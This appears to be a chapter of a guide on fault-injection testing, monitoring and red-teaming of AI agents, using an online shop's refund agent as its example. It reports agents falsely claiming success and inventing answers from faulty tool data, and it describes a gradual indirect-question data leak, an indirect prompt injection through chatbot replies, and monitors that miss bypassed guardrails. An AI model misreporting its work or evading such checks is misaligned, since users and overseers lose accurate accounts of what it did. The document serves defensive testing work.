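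Suppose an injected fault makes an agent's delivery-status lookup return nothing, and the agent refunds 12 of the 20 test orders without triggering an alert. The traces show that the monitor takes the delivery status from the same lookup, so it has no record of a delivered parcel. The alerting rule looked correct, but the fault that misled the agent also disabled the check on it. Having the monitor query the courier separately would fix this.

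Finally, the team removes the injector, reverses the test refunds, closes any test alerts and deletes whatever the agent saved to memory during the runs. They then run one more order without an injected fault to confirm that the system is back to normal.

### Where a fault can enter

An injector can act wherever information enters or leaves an agent. The table gives typical faults at four such points, with examples from the shop.

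| Injection point | Typical faults | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model call | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed, cut-off or empty reply | The model's plan breaks off before the step that checks the delivery record |
| Tool call | Delay, timeout, rate limit, missing tool, refused permission, empty result, outdated or wrong data, changed format | The order database renames "amount" to "total" |
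| Message between agents | Delay, loss, truncation | The refund agent receives a customer's request without its last sentence |
| Stored memory | Altered entry, outdated entry still active, planted entry, missing information | The agent keeps using last year's refund limit |

Under a rate limit, a service refuses to answer when it has received too many calls in a given period. Unlike after a timeout, an immediate retry is likely to fail too.

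Memory faults are harder to stage because the agent may not read the altered entry until much later. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose note that a user prefers black running shoes is changed to say red. In another example, an old preference for economy flights stays active after the user has switched to business class. An injector can also add an entry that no step in the trace produced, which suggests a simple rule that alerts on any memory entry without a recorded origin. That rule wouldn't detect an omission. *MemDoctor* (2026) simulates omissions by having a model delete information that a later question needs and leave a record that still reads normally.

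A fault's persistence matters as much as its type. A transient fault disappears after one call, an intermittent one comes and goes, and a permanent one stays until somebody repairs it. Retrying will get an agent past a transient fault and sometimes past an intermittent one, but never past a permanent one.

Some failures don't fit in the table because every component works. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* mentions a required approval that arrives late, another team's change to an input format, and a downstream system that rejects what the agent produced. AWS considers these the failures most often missed, because monitoring can show a healthy system even when its results are wrong or incomplete. The shop could simulate a late approval by having a test supervisor leave a refund request unanswered for two days.

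### How the injector works

For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built a fault injector for MCP connections between agents and their tools. The injector is a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and the tool's server. It looks like the server to the agent and like the agent to the server, so neither needs changes. For each call, the proxy reads the tool's name and inputs, decides whether to inject a fault, carries out the decision and records it. It bases these decisions on a random sequence, which the tester can repeat by starting from the same number.

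The proxy can produce a timeout or an error message without contacting the tool, but to return wrong data, it first forwards the call and then alters the real answer. This is harmless for a parcel lookup, but with a refund call, the refund has already gone through by the time the shop's testers corrupt the reply.

A proxy might itself also affect the agent, so Iannillo and colleagues ran every task in a third condition, with the proxy connected but injecting no faults. The proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call and had no statistically significant effect on the agents' scores.

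*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that combines fault injection with tracing. It uses OpenTelemetry's format, in which every operation in a trace has its own record, called a span. When the tool delays a message between two agents, it keeps the message's span in its usual place and adds fields recording that it injected a fault, the fault's type and the rule it followed. The tester can therefore see which operation each fault affected without having to work it out from a separate log. The clean and faulted runs also have the same structure, so the tester can compare them side by side.

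These labels can spoil a test of alerts, though, because a monitor built on a language model might read "fault injected: true" and raise an alert for that reason alone. The team should hide the labels from the monitor but keep them for the analysis, so that nobody counts staged failures as real ones.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried the tool on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Delaying one message by one second lengthened runs by 59 seconds on average, compared with 1.3 seconds in a small two-agent demonstration. They take the difference as a sign that small delays cascade through a system with many messages. But the median increase in ChatDev was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs must have pulled up the average. Since a one-second pause also doesn't change what any agent reads, ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the effect.

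### Errors that agents can see

Agents usually recover from a brief, visible error. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and judged success by the final state of the system, such as whether the right passenger had a confirmed flight. Of the 1,280 runs, some had faults, some had reworded instructions and some had both. In the part that tested one type of fault at a time, with 80 runs per type, agents completed 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, because agents tended to give up when they should have waited and retried. That is plausible, but the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four runs out of 80.

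Iannillo and colleagues got much worse results. To find out how tools fail in practice, they collected reports from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had a model classify 57,240 discussion threads. They then injected faults in the same proportions: about 71% explicit errors, 19% wrong or malformed content, and 10% delays or calls that never returned. Permanent faults made up 91% of the total. The experiment crossed two models with three agent frameworks, three conditions (no proxy, an idle proxy and a proxy injecting faults), 25 tasks and three repetitions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Another model scored task completion, and the average fell from 8.08 out of 10 with the idle proxy to 3.23 with injected faults.

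The two studies differ mainly in how long their faults last. In Gupta's tests, a retry often worked. In the MCP study, most faulted runs were given a permanent fault at the first tool call, and it affected every later call to any tool. Hardly any agent could have done the task properly under those conditions. Agents also got no credit for admitting this. One reported that its map search was unavailable, offered another approach and received zero. Bug reports also overrepresent permanent faults, because people rarely report a problem that disappears by itself, so Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress test. The drop to 3.23 is best read as the result of an agent's tools staying broken.

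The agents' traces show that they treated every failure as temporary. They repeated calls with small changes to the inputs or switched to another tool. The researchers found no agent that worked out that a fault was permanent in the reasoning they examined. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

### Wrong results that look normal

Agents do worst when a call succeeds but returns something false. Mazumder and Lia tested five agent configurations on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 fault types. An agent passed if it handled the fault properly, for instance by reporting a timeout instead of inventing a result, even if it didn't finish the task. The best configuration passed 105 scenarios and the worst 77. On average, the configurations passed 8.6 of 10 scenarios with timeouts and 9.4 with server errors, but only 5.0 with outdated data and 4.2 with empty results. When asked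 for India's current population, three of the five presented an injected 2011 census figure as the latest one, although the tool's response included the year.

Mazumder and Lia then added standard remedies to the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten. Retries also fixed refused permissions. They wouldn't normally do so, but AgentCheck changes only one response, so the second attempt reaches the working tool. With outdated data, the agent passed three or four scenarios in ten no matter which remedy it had. Retries can't help there because nothing signals that one is needed.

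Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, separated honest failures from invented answers. They ran four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and designed each task so that an agent could still reach the answer by another route. Across 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1%, and stated something false in 17.3%. The type of fault made a large difference:

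| Fault | False answer | Honest failure | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete data | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| Malformed output | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Timeout | 15% | 25% | 60% |
| Permission denied | 15% | 78% | 7% |
| Locked database | 6% | 39% | 55% |

In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data at first contact and builds its answer on it. Model replies can have the same kind of fault. AgentChaos, which alters model replies, reports that cut-off and empty ones spread silently and do more harm than faults that look more severe.

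*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* directly measured how often agents notice injected faults. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. But they reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, so even the lower figure somewhat overstates how often they noticed wrong values. An extra instruction to check each tool result made no difference.

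### Actions that may or may not have happened

A tool can also report success without having done anything. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an airline agent that changes reservations. The tool confirmed the change but left the reservation as it was. In 101 of 141 runs, the agent relied on the false confirmation, typically by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged reservation, and in 27 it saw it only after telling the customer or taking another step based on the change. In the remaining 17, which are the most troubling, the agent already had the correct information and still relied on the confirmation. Removing a small interface cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again increased reliance on the false confirmation from 76 of the 115 paired runs to all 115.

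In the reverse case, an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. If the connection drops after the shop's agent sends a refund, retrying may pay the customer twice, but assuming the refund succeeded may leave the customer with nothing. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, studied this problem in the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. Xu captured 96 model responses, replayed them under ten classes of fault, and ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

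The full version of the runtime records each action in a ledger before sending it. It also gives each action an identifier so that the receiving system can detect and ignore repeats, a property called idempotency. After a crash, the runtime checks with the receiving system whether the action took place. In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, this version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117 trials.

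When Xu switched off that last step, the query to the receiving system, the runtime still repeated no actions. But in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, it couldn't establish whether the action had happened, which is the result the paper's title refers to. Preventing duplicates and finding out what happened are separate protections, and the shop's refund tool needs both. They slowed Xu's implementation, which handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest version. Xu's implementation also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when a fault kept it from saving its evidence.

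Xu fixed the model's responses in advance, so the study tests the runtime and doesn't show how a model would react to a lost reply. The many trials also reuse the same 24 cases on both platforms, so they provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

### Whether larger models do better

Larger models sometimes perform better under faults. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave the correct answer in 33.0% of faulted runs, compared with 18.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version, and gave fewer false answers. But when Iannillo and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's open models, the 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter one. In Gupta's study, GPT-4o cost 82 times as much to run as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was no more reliable.

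Overall ability is also a weak predictor of how a model fails. In tests by Kaynar and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar shares of correct answers (67.6% and 62.9%), but Haiku gave a false answer in 19.0% of runs and DeepSeek in 5.5%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models that reason at length before acting detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their standard counterparts. The reasoning models changed their plans more often and recovered about equally well.

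He and colleagues used the newest models in these studies, and those models differed widely in how often they checked a reservation before relying on the reported change. GPT-5.6 Luna checked in all 29 runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in two of 25, DeepSeek's lighter Flash model in 25 of 30, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in none. A team that upgrades its model should therefore repeat its fault tests even if the new model is better at everything else. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, which may cope better.

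### Coping with a fault and raising an alert

Most of these experiments measure whether the agent finishes the task, admits the problem or makes something up. An alert may still fire when the agent copes, or fail to fire when it doesn't. If an agent retries a failed lookup and gets the right answer, an alert would waste somebody's time. An agent that accepts an empty tracking result and pays a refund has failed, but a rule that counts error messages won't fire because the empty result didn't produce any.

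The studies' data suggest that a common rule for catching agents stuck in a loop, which alerts on three or more consecutive calls to the same failing tool, would perform badly. It would have flagged only 38 of the 450 runs that Iannillo and colleagues made with the fault mix switched on. It would also have flagged the less dangerous runs. With permanent faults, Kaynar and colleagues found false answers in 7.0% of runs where the agent had retried a failing call three or more times, and in 20.7% of runs where it had retried at most once.

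Kaynar and colleagues are an exception because they also tested a monitor. An early version used a language model to judge whether the agent's final answer was invented, but this rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 against 46). The later version mostly uses ordinary code, which checks whether the values in the answer appear in any tool result and recalculates sums and averages. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer. A language model also monitors the run after an error appears. Together these measures cut false answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and raised correct ones from 45.6% to 56.3%. However, the code compares the answer only with what the tools returned, so the $32,000 total would pass because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

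Any of these experiments can also test alerts with little extra work. The team passes the traces of both the clean and the faulted runs to the monitor and records whether each run triggered an alert, how severe the alert was and who received it. Without the clean runs, a monitor that flags every run would look perfect. The team can also test a rule based on Xu's unresolved actions. The ledger already marks these actions as unfinished, so a monitor can alert a person to any refund that stays unfinished for more than a few minutes.

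### A test copy or the live system

The 2018 chaos engineering paper points out that injecting faults into the live system avoids the need to build a realistic copy. This is especially important for alerts, because a copy often sends them to a test channel that no one watches, so it can't show whether the real ones reach the right person. A copy can also differ from what its owners believe. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its supposedly sealed test environment had internet access.

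Injecting faults into a copy of the system is safer because an agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. When Chaos Monkey shuts down a server, the system starts another, but when a fault causes the shop's agent to refuse a legitimate refund, a customer loses money and may not complain. For this reason, Iannillo and colleagues intend their injector for staging environments, which are copies that teams use for final tests before release. Mazumder and Lia advise connecting AgentCheck only to read-only or sandboxed servers, because even its clean run makes real tool calls. According to AWS, a shared staging environment catches new problems faster, while a separate one for chaos tests limits the damage when a team is still exploring what might break.

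For most faults, it is better to test in the copy of the system, since the agent and monitor respond much as they would in the live system if the model, tools and rules are the same. The live system is needed mainly to test whether alerts get from the monitor to the person on duty. The shop can do this without putting a customer at risk, for example by delaying a parcel lookup for a test account, with someone ready to stop the exercise. It can also feed the live monitor a trace recorded in the copy, so that no agent acts at all. If the monitor flags the trace in both the copy and the live system but the payments team gets no alert, the problem is in alert delivery rather than the rule.

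## Whether traces reveal the failures that were injected

A monitor can flag a failure only if the failure leaves a sign in the trace. Someone who injected a fault knows which sign to look for, but a monitor has to find it among hundreds of ordinary steps. Researchers therefore hide the details of the injection and test how well a model can diagnose the run from the trace alone.

Diagnosis can mean noticing that something went wrong, naming the fault, or locating the step or component where it began. To notice a problem, a monitor only has to detect that a run differs from a good one, such as when a refund takes two minutes instead of ten seconds. To name the fault, it also has to distinguish between causes with similar symptoms. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, a fixed network delay reached the receiving agent as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. Timeouts also resulted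 from lost data, broken connections and several other causes. Locating the fault is usually hardest, because the symptom may appear many steps after the cause. A monitor only has to notice a problem to send an alert, but naming the fault helps decide who should receive it, and that person can start in the right place if the fault has been located.

### Ten faults with the labels removed

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested diagnosis with the AgentChaosBench benchmark. They used five systems that query databases, write books, draft social media posts, build web pages and assess job candidates, each with three to five agents. Each system ran five fixed inputs without a fault and then again with each of ten faults, producing 25 fault-free traces and 250 faulty ones. All the agents used the same small model at its least random setting, so differences between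 matching runs should come mainly from the fault.

The researchers removed the injection markers from the traces, kept the answers in a separate file and withheld the folder names, which contained the fault type. They also compared each faulty trace with its fault-free counterpart to confirm that the fault had left the intended sign. If the sign was missing, they repaired the injector instead of dropping the case, because dropping such cases would have left only the easy ones. Delays between agents remained a problem because the time the receiving agent spent on its work varied so much. The injector added about 15 seconds, but the faulty runs measured anywhere from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower than the fault-free ones.

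The median full trace was about 108,000 tokens long, too long for most of the models, so the researchers condensed each span to one line with its duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model tested, did about as well with condensed traces as with full ones, and the cost for all 275 traces fell from $16.45 to $1.91.

Five models ranked the likely faults for each condensed trace. The four smaller Qwen models put the right fault first in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty traces, and DeepSeek did so in 24.8%. Guessing would score about 9%. The models named the right component first in 20% to 31% of cases, and got both the fault and the component right in 8% to 22%. In this test, locating a fault was no harder than naming it, probably because the models only had to find the right component, not the exact step.

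The results varied greatly by fault. The table shows how often two of the models had the right answer among their first three guesses, out of 25 traces per fault.

| Fault | Sign in the trace | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool failure | Error status | 24 | 25 |
| Timeout between agents | Timeout error | 23 | 20 |
| Slow tool | Call takes 15 seconds longer | 11 | 9 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | Recipient differs from the normal run | 10 | 3 |
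| Slow reply between agents | Longer duration, often hidden by normal variation | 7 | 13 |
| Corrupted tool output | Content differs from the normal run | 4 | 5 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | Tool differs from the normal run | 3 | 5 |
| Infinite loop | At least three identical calls | 2 | 6 |
| Bypassed guardrail | Safety check records "pass" when it should block | 1 | 1 |
| Context overflow | Output more than 1.3 times its normal size | 0 | 1 |

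The poor result for loops is surprising because the condensed traces included a count of identical calls. A short program that flags three identical tool calls would catch all 25 loops, since the researchers used the same test to confirm the fault. They left rule-based detectors to future work, so nobody knows how many false alarms the program would raise. It would at least have to ignore the framework's own housekeeping, which produced 1,591 identical entries in one trace.

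Qwen3-14B recognised 24 of the 25 fault-free traces, and DeepSeek recognised 22. Those figures mean little by themselves, because a model that always answered "no fault" would get all 25 right. The models also usually answered "no fault" for traces with bypassed guardrails.

Adding a normal trace of the same input for comparison raised the share of faults that three of the Qwen models named in their top three guesses by 3.9, 4.9 and 10.7 percentage points, with the largest gain for the largest model. Qwen3-14B improved by 55 points on context overflow and 35 on slow tools, where it could compare sizes and durations. Results for corrupted output got 5 to 15 points worse, and results for bypassed guardrails stayed the same or got slightly worse. A working guardrail also returns "pass" for a harmless request, so some traces of bypassed guardrails may contain no evidence of the fault.

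In production, an organisation rarely has a normal run of the same request. It can still record the usual duration and output size for each tool and task, which should provide some of the same benefit. The models had no training or examples for this task, and DeepSeek-v4-pro is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so better diagnosis is probably already possible.

### Messages that arrive with something missing

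Corrupted content is also the main difficulty when agents depend on each other's messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* groups the faults a receiving agent can see into seven classes: messages that are late, missing, repeated, out of date, wrong in meaning, incomplete or in the wrong format. The study covered more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum use, software engineering and office work. In the main experiment, a fault took effect in 15,882 runs, and 80.2% of those runs failed.

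Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% for incomplete messages, 26.3% for corrupted ones and 10.0% for outdated ones. It was 2.3% when a request for work got lost, and zero when a message carrying evidence got lost or missed its deadline. Ordinary software can detect that a message is absent, but an incomplete message can still be valid in form.

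In one run, an agent sent its evidence to a second agent for verification, and the injector removed three required fields from the message. The verifier accepted the message anyway. The final answer was still correct, and the study counted the run as a failure only because the required evidence was missing. Some of the silent failures may therefore have done no harm to the user. Missing evidence would matter much more for a loan decision than for finding a book title on a forum.

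The researchers injected faults into requests for work, results coming back from tools, and the handoff of evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. No stage was always the most vulnerable, and a lost message did the most damage when no later step could supply the same information. In website administration, agents could often recover from a lost tool result by reading another table. In 110 runs with a DeepSeek model that lost a tool result, 82 received another table and 74 of those succeeded, while the other 28 all failed. When the evidence handoff was lost, every run failed if the evidence had only one route to the deciding agent, but at least 94.4% succeeded if there was a second route.

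The second route raised overall success under faults from about 3% to 53.0%, but it mostly prevented failures that were already easy to see. Silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6% of runs, and their share of the remaining failures grew from about 18% to 51.6%. An organisation that adds redundancy may therefore see far fewer alerts but still have nearly as many silent failures.

Different faults also needed different protection. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates raised success from 0% to 100% for those two faults but did little for bad evidence. For that, agents had to check the evidence against a list of requirements and reread the source if something was missing. This raised success from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages, but it stopped working when the same fault affected the second reading. In a separate test with two routes, every run succeeded, yet an agent had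 accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of the faulted runs. This weakness would trigger an alert on the failed evidence check but not one on the final result.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once someone knows that a run failed, they still have to find where it went wrong. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool of the same name that looks for the first error from which the agent never recovers. The tool converts the trace to a standard format, then uses a model to write checks based on the tools' specifications, any written policy and the earlier steps. It runs each check at the steps where it applies and logs violations with the evidence. Another model then reads the trace and the log, identifies the step where that error occurred and assigns it one of nine causes. In one run, a shopping agent told a customer that there were 11 T-shirt options. AgentRx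 wrote a check that recounted the options in the tool's reply and found a different number.

To test AgentRx, people annotated 170 failed runs, spending 20 to 24 minutes on each. The table shows how often AgentRx found the exact failure step, compared with a plain model that read the trace without the extra evidence.

| Type of task | Plain model | AgentRx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retail customer service | 29.9% | 42.7% |
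| Cloud incidents | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed tasks from earlier studies | 51.9% | 61.5% |

These gains of 2 to 13 percentage points are smaller than the headline figures. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* announced a gain of 23.6 points on an earlier set of 115 runs, and the paper's average improvement of 75% is a relative gain over an older method. The AgentRx column also shows the best result from several versions for each type of task. For cloud incidents, that version used only a checklist of causes and none of the logged violations. Those runs had few steps to search, with a median of three.

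The logged violations can also mislead. In one run, an agent based its plan on a PDF download that had never happened. AgentRx instead identified the cause as a safety block at step 51, which was a real problem but a consequence of the earlier error. AgentRx costs about $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the plain model, but that is still much cheaper than 20 minutes of an engineer's time, and an engineer can check its evidence.

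Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and looked for an action that had made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 runs. In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person while it could still have finished the task. The share varied from none to 87.4% with other agents and tasks. They labeled runs without a decisive step at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On three of their task sets, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time without reading the trace, so a high score for locating failures can mean very little. For an early stop, an alert such as "no refund issued" is more useful than a step number.

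### When the agent reports success

An early stop is easy to miss if the agent says it finished. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight model families and found that the agent falsely claimed success in 36% of them. The share was nearly half for airline and retail tasks but 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Across models, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

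Many organisations would use a language model to review such runs. Advani tried five models with several prompts. Given one false success and one real one, the best combination ranked them correctly only 64% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Confident closing messages misled the models, and giving them the full task specification didn't help. A simple classifier based on word frequencies got about 83%. If people read the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. But half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

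Naagarajan and Streif also found that a language model was no better than guessing at spotting failed runs. The best signal in their tests was the agent model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action. An organisation can record these only if it runs the model itself. Even then, most of the resulting alerts would be false when failures are rare. None of these monitors checks the database, which shows whether a run failed.

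### One silent failure, step by step

Suppose a customer returns a $30 lamp and a $45 kettle to the online shop. The refund agent handles both in one call, but the payment service has an internal fault.

| Step | What the trace shows | What actually happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The customer asks for both refunds | The customer is owed $75 |
| 2 | The order lookup confirms both returns | The lookup is correct |
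| 3 | The agent requests refunds of $30 and $45 | The service pays $30, then fails |
| 4 | The service replies "success" | The other $45 is still unpaid |
| 5 | The agent writes, "Your $75 refund is on its way" | The customer will get $30 |

A rule that counts errors finds none, and the duration and number of calls are normal. A language model that reads the trace finds a confirmed refund and a friendly message. Even a check of the payment service's records can miss the problem if it only tests whether a refund exists for this order, because a refund does exist.

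Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) warn against checks of this kind in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, and recommend stating everything that must be true after an action. For this refund, the payment service must have a record for each item with the right order number and amount. The monitor should look up these records itself after step 4 and add the result to the trace. It would find $30 where the agent reported $75, and raise an alert before the customer has to complain.

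The lookup should not come too early, because some services take time to show a change. Mansoor and colleagues therefore allow a check to return "unknown" as well as true or false. The shop could repeat an unknown check for five minutes, then alert a person if the result is still unknown. In their simulations, which used only two tasks and one small model, checking before any retry reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions at the highest fault level from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) also found that checking results reduced false claims of completion overall, but not for a GPT model that was already cautious in its claims.

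A check for the expected refund would still miss an unexpected change elsewhere. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent approved to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes that change but also automatically creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, lists all the approved changes in advance, makes the agent's changes provisionally, and compares the two before saving anything. A missing, altered, repeated or additional change stops the run.

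In a test on 12 business tasks, the researchers produced 117 runs with an incorrect result. EffectMatch stopped all of them, while a system that cancelled a run only after a tool error stopped none. EffectMatch also accepted all 36 clean runs. This perfect score is less impressive because every fault altered the same data that EffectMatch compares. Writing the list of approved changes is difficult, and the researchers did it by hand for these tasks. If an outside service can't hold a change provisionally, EffectMatch can only report a mismatch after the change has been made.

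Outcome checks also cover only what somebody thought to specify. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 silent failures in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks. In these failures, the agents' work passed its tests but didn't meet security requirements.

### Which check suits which fault

Simple thresholds are enough to detect faults that change a status, a duration or a count. Detecting a fault that changes the meaning of a message or the result of an action requires comparing the agent's own account with an outside source.

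| Failure | Suitable check |
| --- | --- |
| Tool error or timeout | Alert on the error status, or on repeated errors if the agent usually recovers |
| Slow tool, oversized output | Threshold based on the normal range for that tool and task |
| Loop | Count of identical tool calls |
| Wrong tool or wrong agent | List of permitted tools and recipients for each type of task |
| Incomplete or corrupted message | Required fields, and a second reading from the source |
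| Early stop, false success, missing or extra change | Comparison of the database with the approved result |
| Bypassed guardrail | Independent check of the request against the policy |

Current monitors mostly miss bypassed guardrails, plausible but wrong data, and false reports of success. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in Wu's personal assistant system, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In one, error messages ended up in the data for a nightly summary, and the model turned them into a confident report about a "Hugging Face platform crisis".

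About 70% of the incidents were found because a person read the system's output and thought something was wrong. This is one developer's system, and Wu included only silent incidents, so the figure doesn't apply to failures in general. The checks could also fail silently, and for months 67 of them ran no code but reported that everything was fine. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught, and seeing no alert.

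## How red-team exercises and response drills are run

Organisations run red-team exercises and response drills in addition to fault tests. In a red-team exercise, people or programs act as an adversary within agreed limits. They can try something else when a monitor catches them, as a real attacker would, whereas an injected fault stays the same. In a response drill, staff rehearse what they do after an alert. Most fault tests end once the alert fires, but an alert only helps if somebody acts on it. One event can combine the two, with testers attacking an agent while the people on duty deal with the alerts.

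### What an adversary can find

IMDA describes a test at City Developments Limited (CDL), a Singapore property company. CDL's staff use an internal agent system to ask about business data, and each user may see only part of it. CDL considered data leakage a key risk, so Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, checked whether the system showed users only the data they were allowed to see. Knovel used seven user accounts and four domains of data (property, finance, commercial and hospitality), for 28 combinations.

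The testers logged in with a restricted account, held an ordinary conversation and gradually introduced indirect questions about data outside the account's domain. For example, a property user might ask about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those given to an authorised account, since even a vague reply can reveal a real figure.

The system generally blocked direct requests. It also refused an indirect question at the start of a new conversation, but answered the same question after several legitimate ones. A script that asked each forbidden question once, in a fresh session, would have missed this. Knovel's testers found it because they changed their approach when the direct requests failed. After CDL fixed the problem, Knovel repeated the tests and confirmed that the leak was closed, but the system, which had previously explained how it reached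 its answers, now refused to do so. The work took Knovel about 240 hours and CDL 50.

Knovel was testing access limits, but the result also matters for alerts. A rule that alerts on refused requests would have fired on the failed attempts and missed the successful one, which the system did not refuse. To catch the leak, a monitor would have to compare the data in each answer with the user's permissions.

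GovTech used red-teaming to prepare for giving its coding agents wider permissions. Before the first phase of its rollout, it tested the agents for common failures and threats, such as compromised MCP servers. During that phase, which was limited to GovTech employees and lower-risk systems, the agency built central logging and monitoring and a route from a sandbox to approved servers. Testers then checked whether these guardrails would hold against external threats. This order is sensible because testers could find any gaps before other agencies' developers depended on the controls.

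IMDA's account gives no results, however, and GovTech has since replaced the design's complex local containers with the coding tools' own sandboxes and, where available, a Cloudflare-managed gateway. A red-team result applies only to the design the testers attacked, so a change like this calls for another exercise.

Outsiders can test the monitoring itself. In 2026 a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems. The exercise found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

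### Choosing a scenario

Scenarios come from past incidents and from threat models, which describe who might attack a system or what might go wrong with it. Audits supply more scenarios by identifying alerting rules that have never fired and risks that no rule covers.

Red teams need to adapt a general list of threats to the agent they are testing. IMDA describes a trial in which Google and three Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one use, the agent tested the safety of other organisations' chatbots, so it had to read their replies. An attacker could set up a chatbot whose replies contained harmful instructions. The testers staged this attack, and in some instances the agent visited web addresses when the chatbot told it to. Any list of threats would have included indirect prompt injection, but someone had to consider this agent's task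 to see that the injection could come from a chatbot's replies.

When the scenario comes from a past incident, planners should change some details, or staff may pass the exercise by remembering what happened last time. An exercise based on the Meta incident could have an agent put bad advice in a support ticket instead of a forum post. A rule that checks only forum posts would miss the advice, and so might an employee who has learnt to distrust agents on the forum.

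The planners also write down which alert they expect, who should receive it and what that person should do. Without this record, almost any response can look adequate afterwards.

### Agreeing limits and deciding who is told

Before an exercise starts, the testers and the system owners agree on its limits in writing. The agreement lists the accounts, systems and data that the testers may use, the actions they may not take, the start and end times, and the people who can stop the exercise. If the exercise touches a service that another company runs, such as the shop's payment service, that company must also agree. When the testers use agents as attackers, the agents' instructions need to include the same limits.

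At least two people should know the full plan for an exercise: a lead, who runs it, and an observer, whose only job is to watch for harm. The managers of the affected teams usually need to know too. Whether to tell the people who will receive the alerts depends on what the exercise is meant to test. An announced drill is enough to find out whether the written instructions work. It can't show whether anyone normally checks the alert queue on a Friday afternoon, because people who know about the drill will be watching the queue.

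During an unannounced drill, staff who believe the attack is real may shut down a live service or warn customers. The observer should be close enough to step in, and staff should have a number to call to ask whether an event is an exercise. The person who answers must be able to say with certainty that an event is not part of the drill, because a real attack can happen at the same time.

Organisations can start with tabletop exercises, which take an hour or two and endanger nothing. Staff talk through their emergency runbooks, the written instructions for handling particular failures. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* places these exercises at the third of its five maturity levels. At the fourth, staff carry out the procedures from start to finish in a non-production environment. Tabletop exercises can miss problems because people can only report what they believe. Someone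 may say, "Then I'd suspend the agent," without anyone discovering that they lack the permission to do so.

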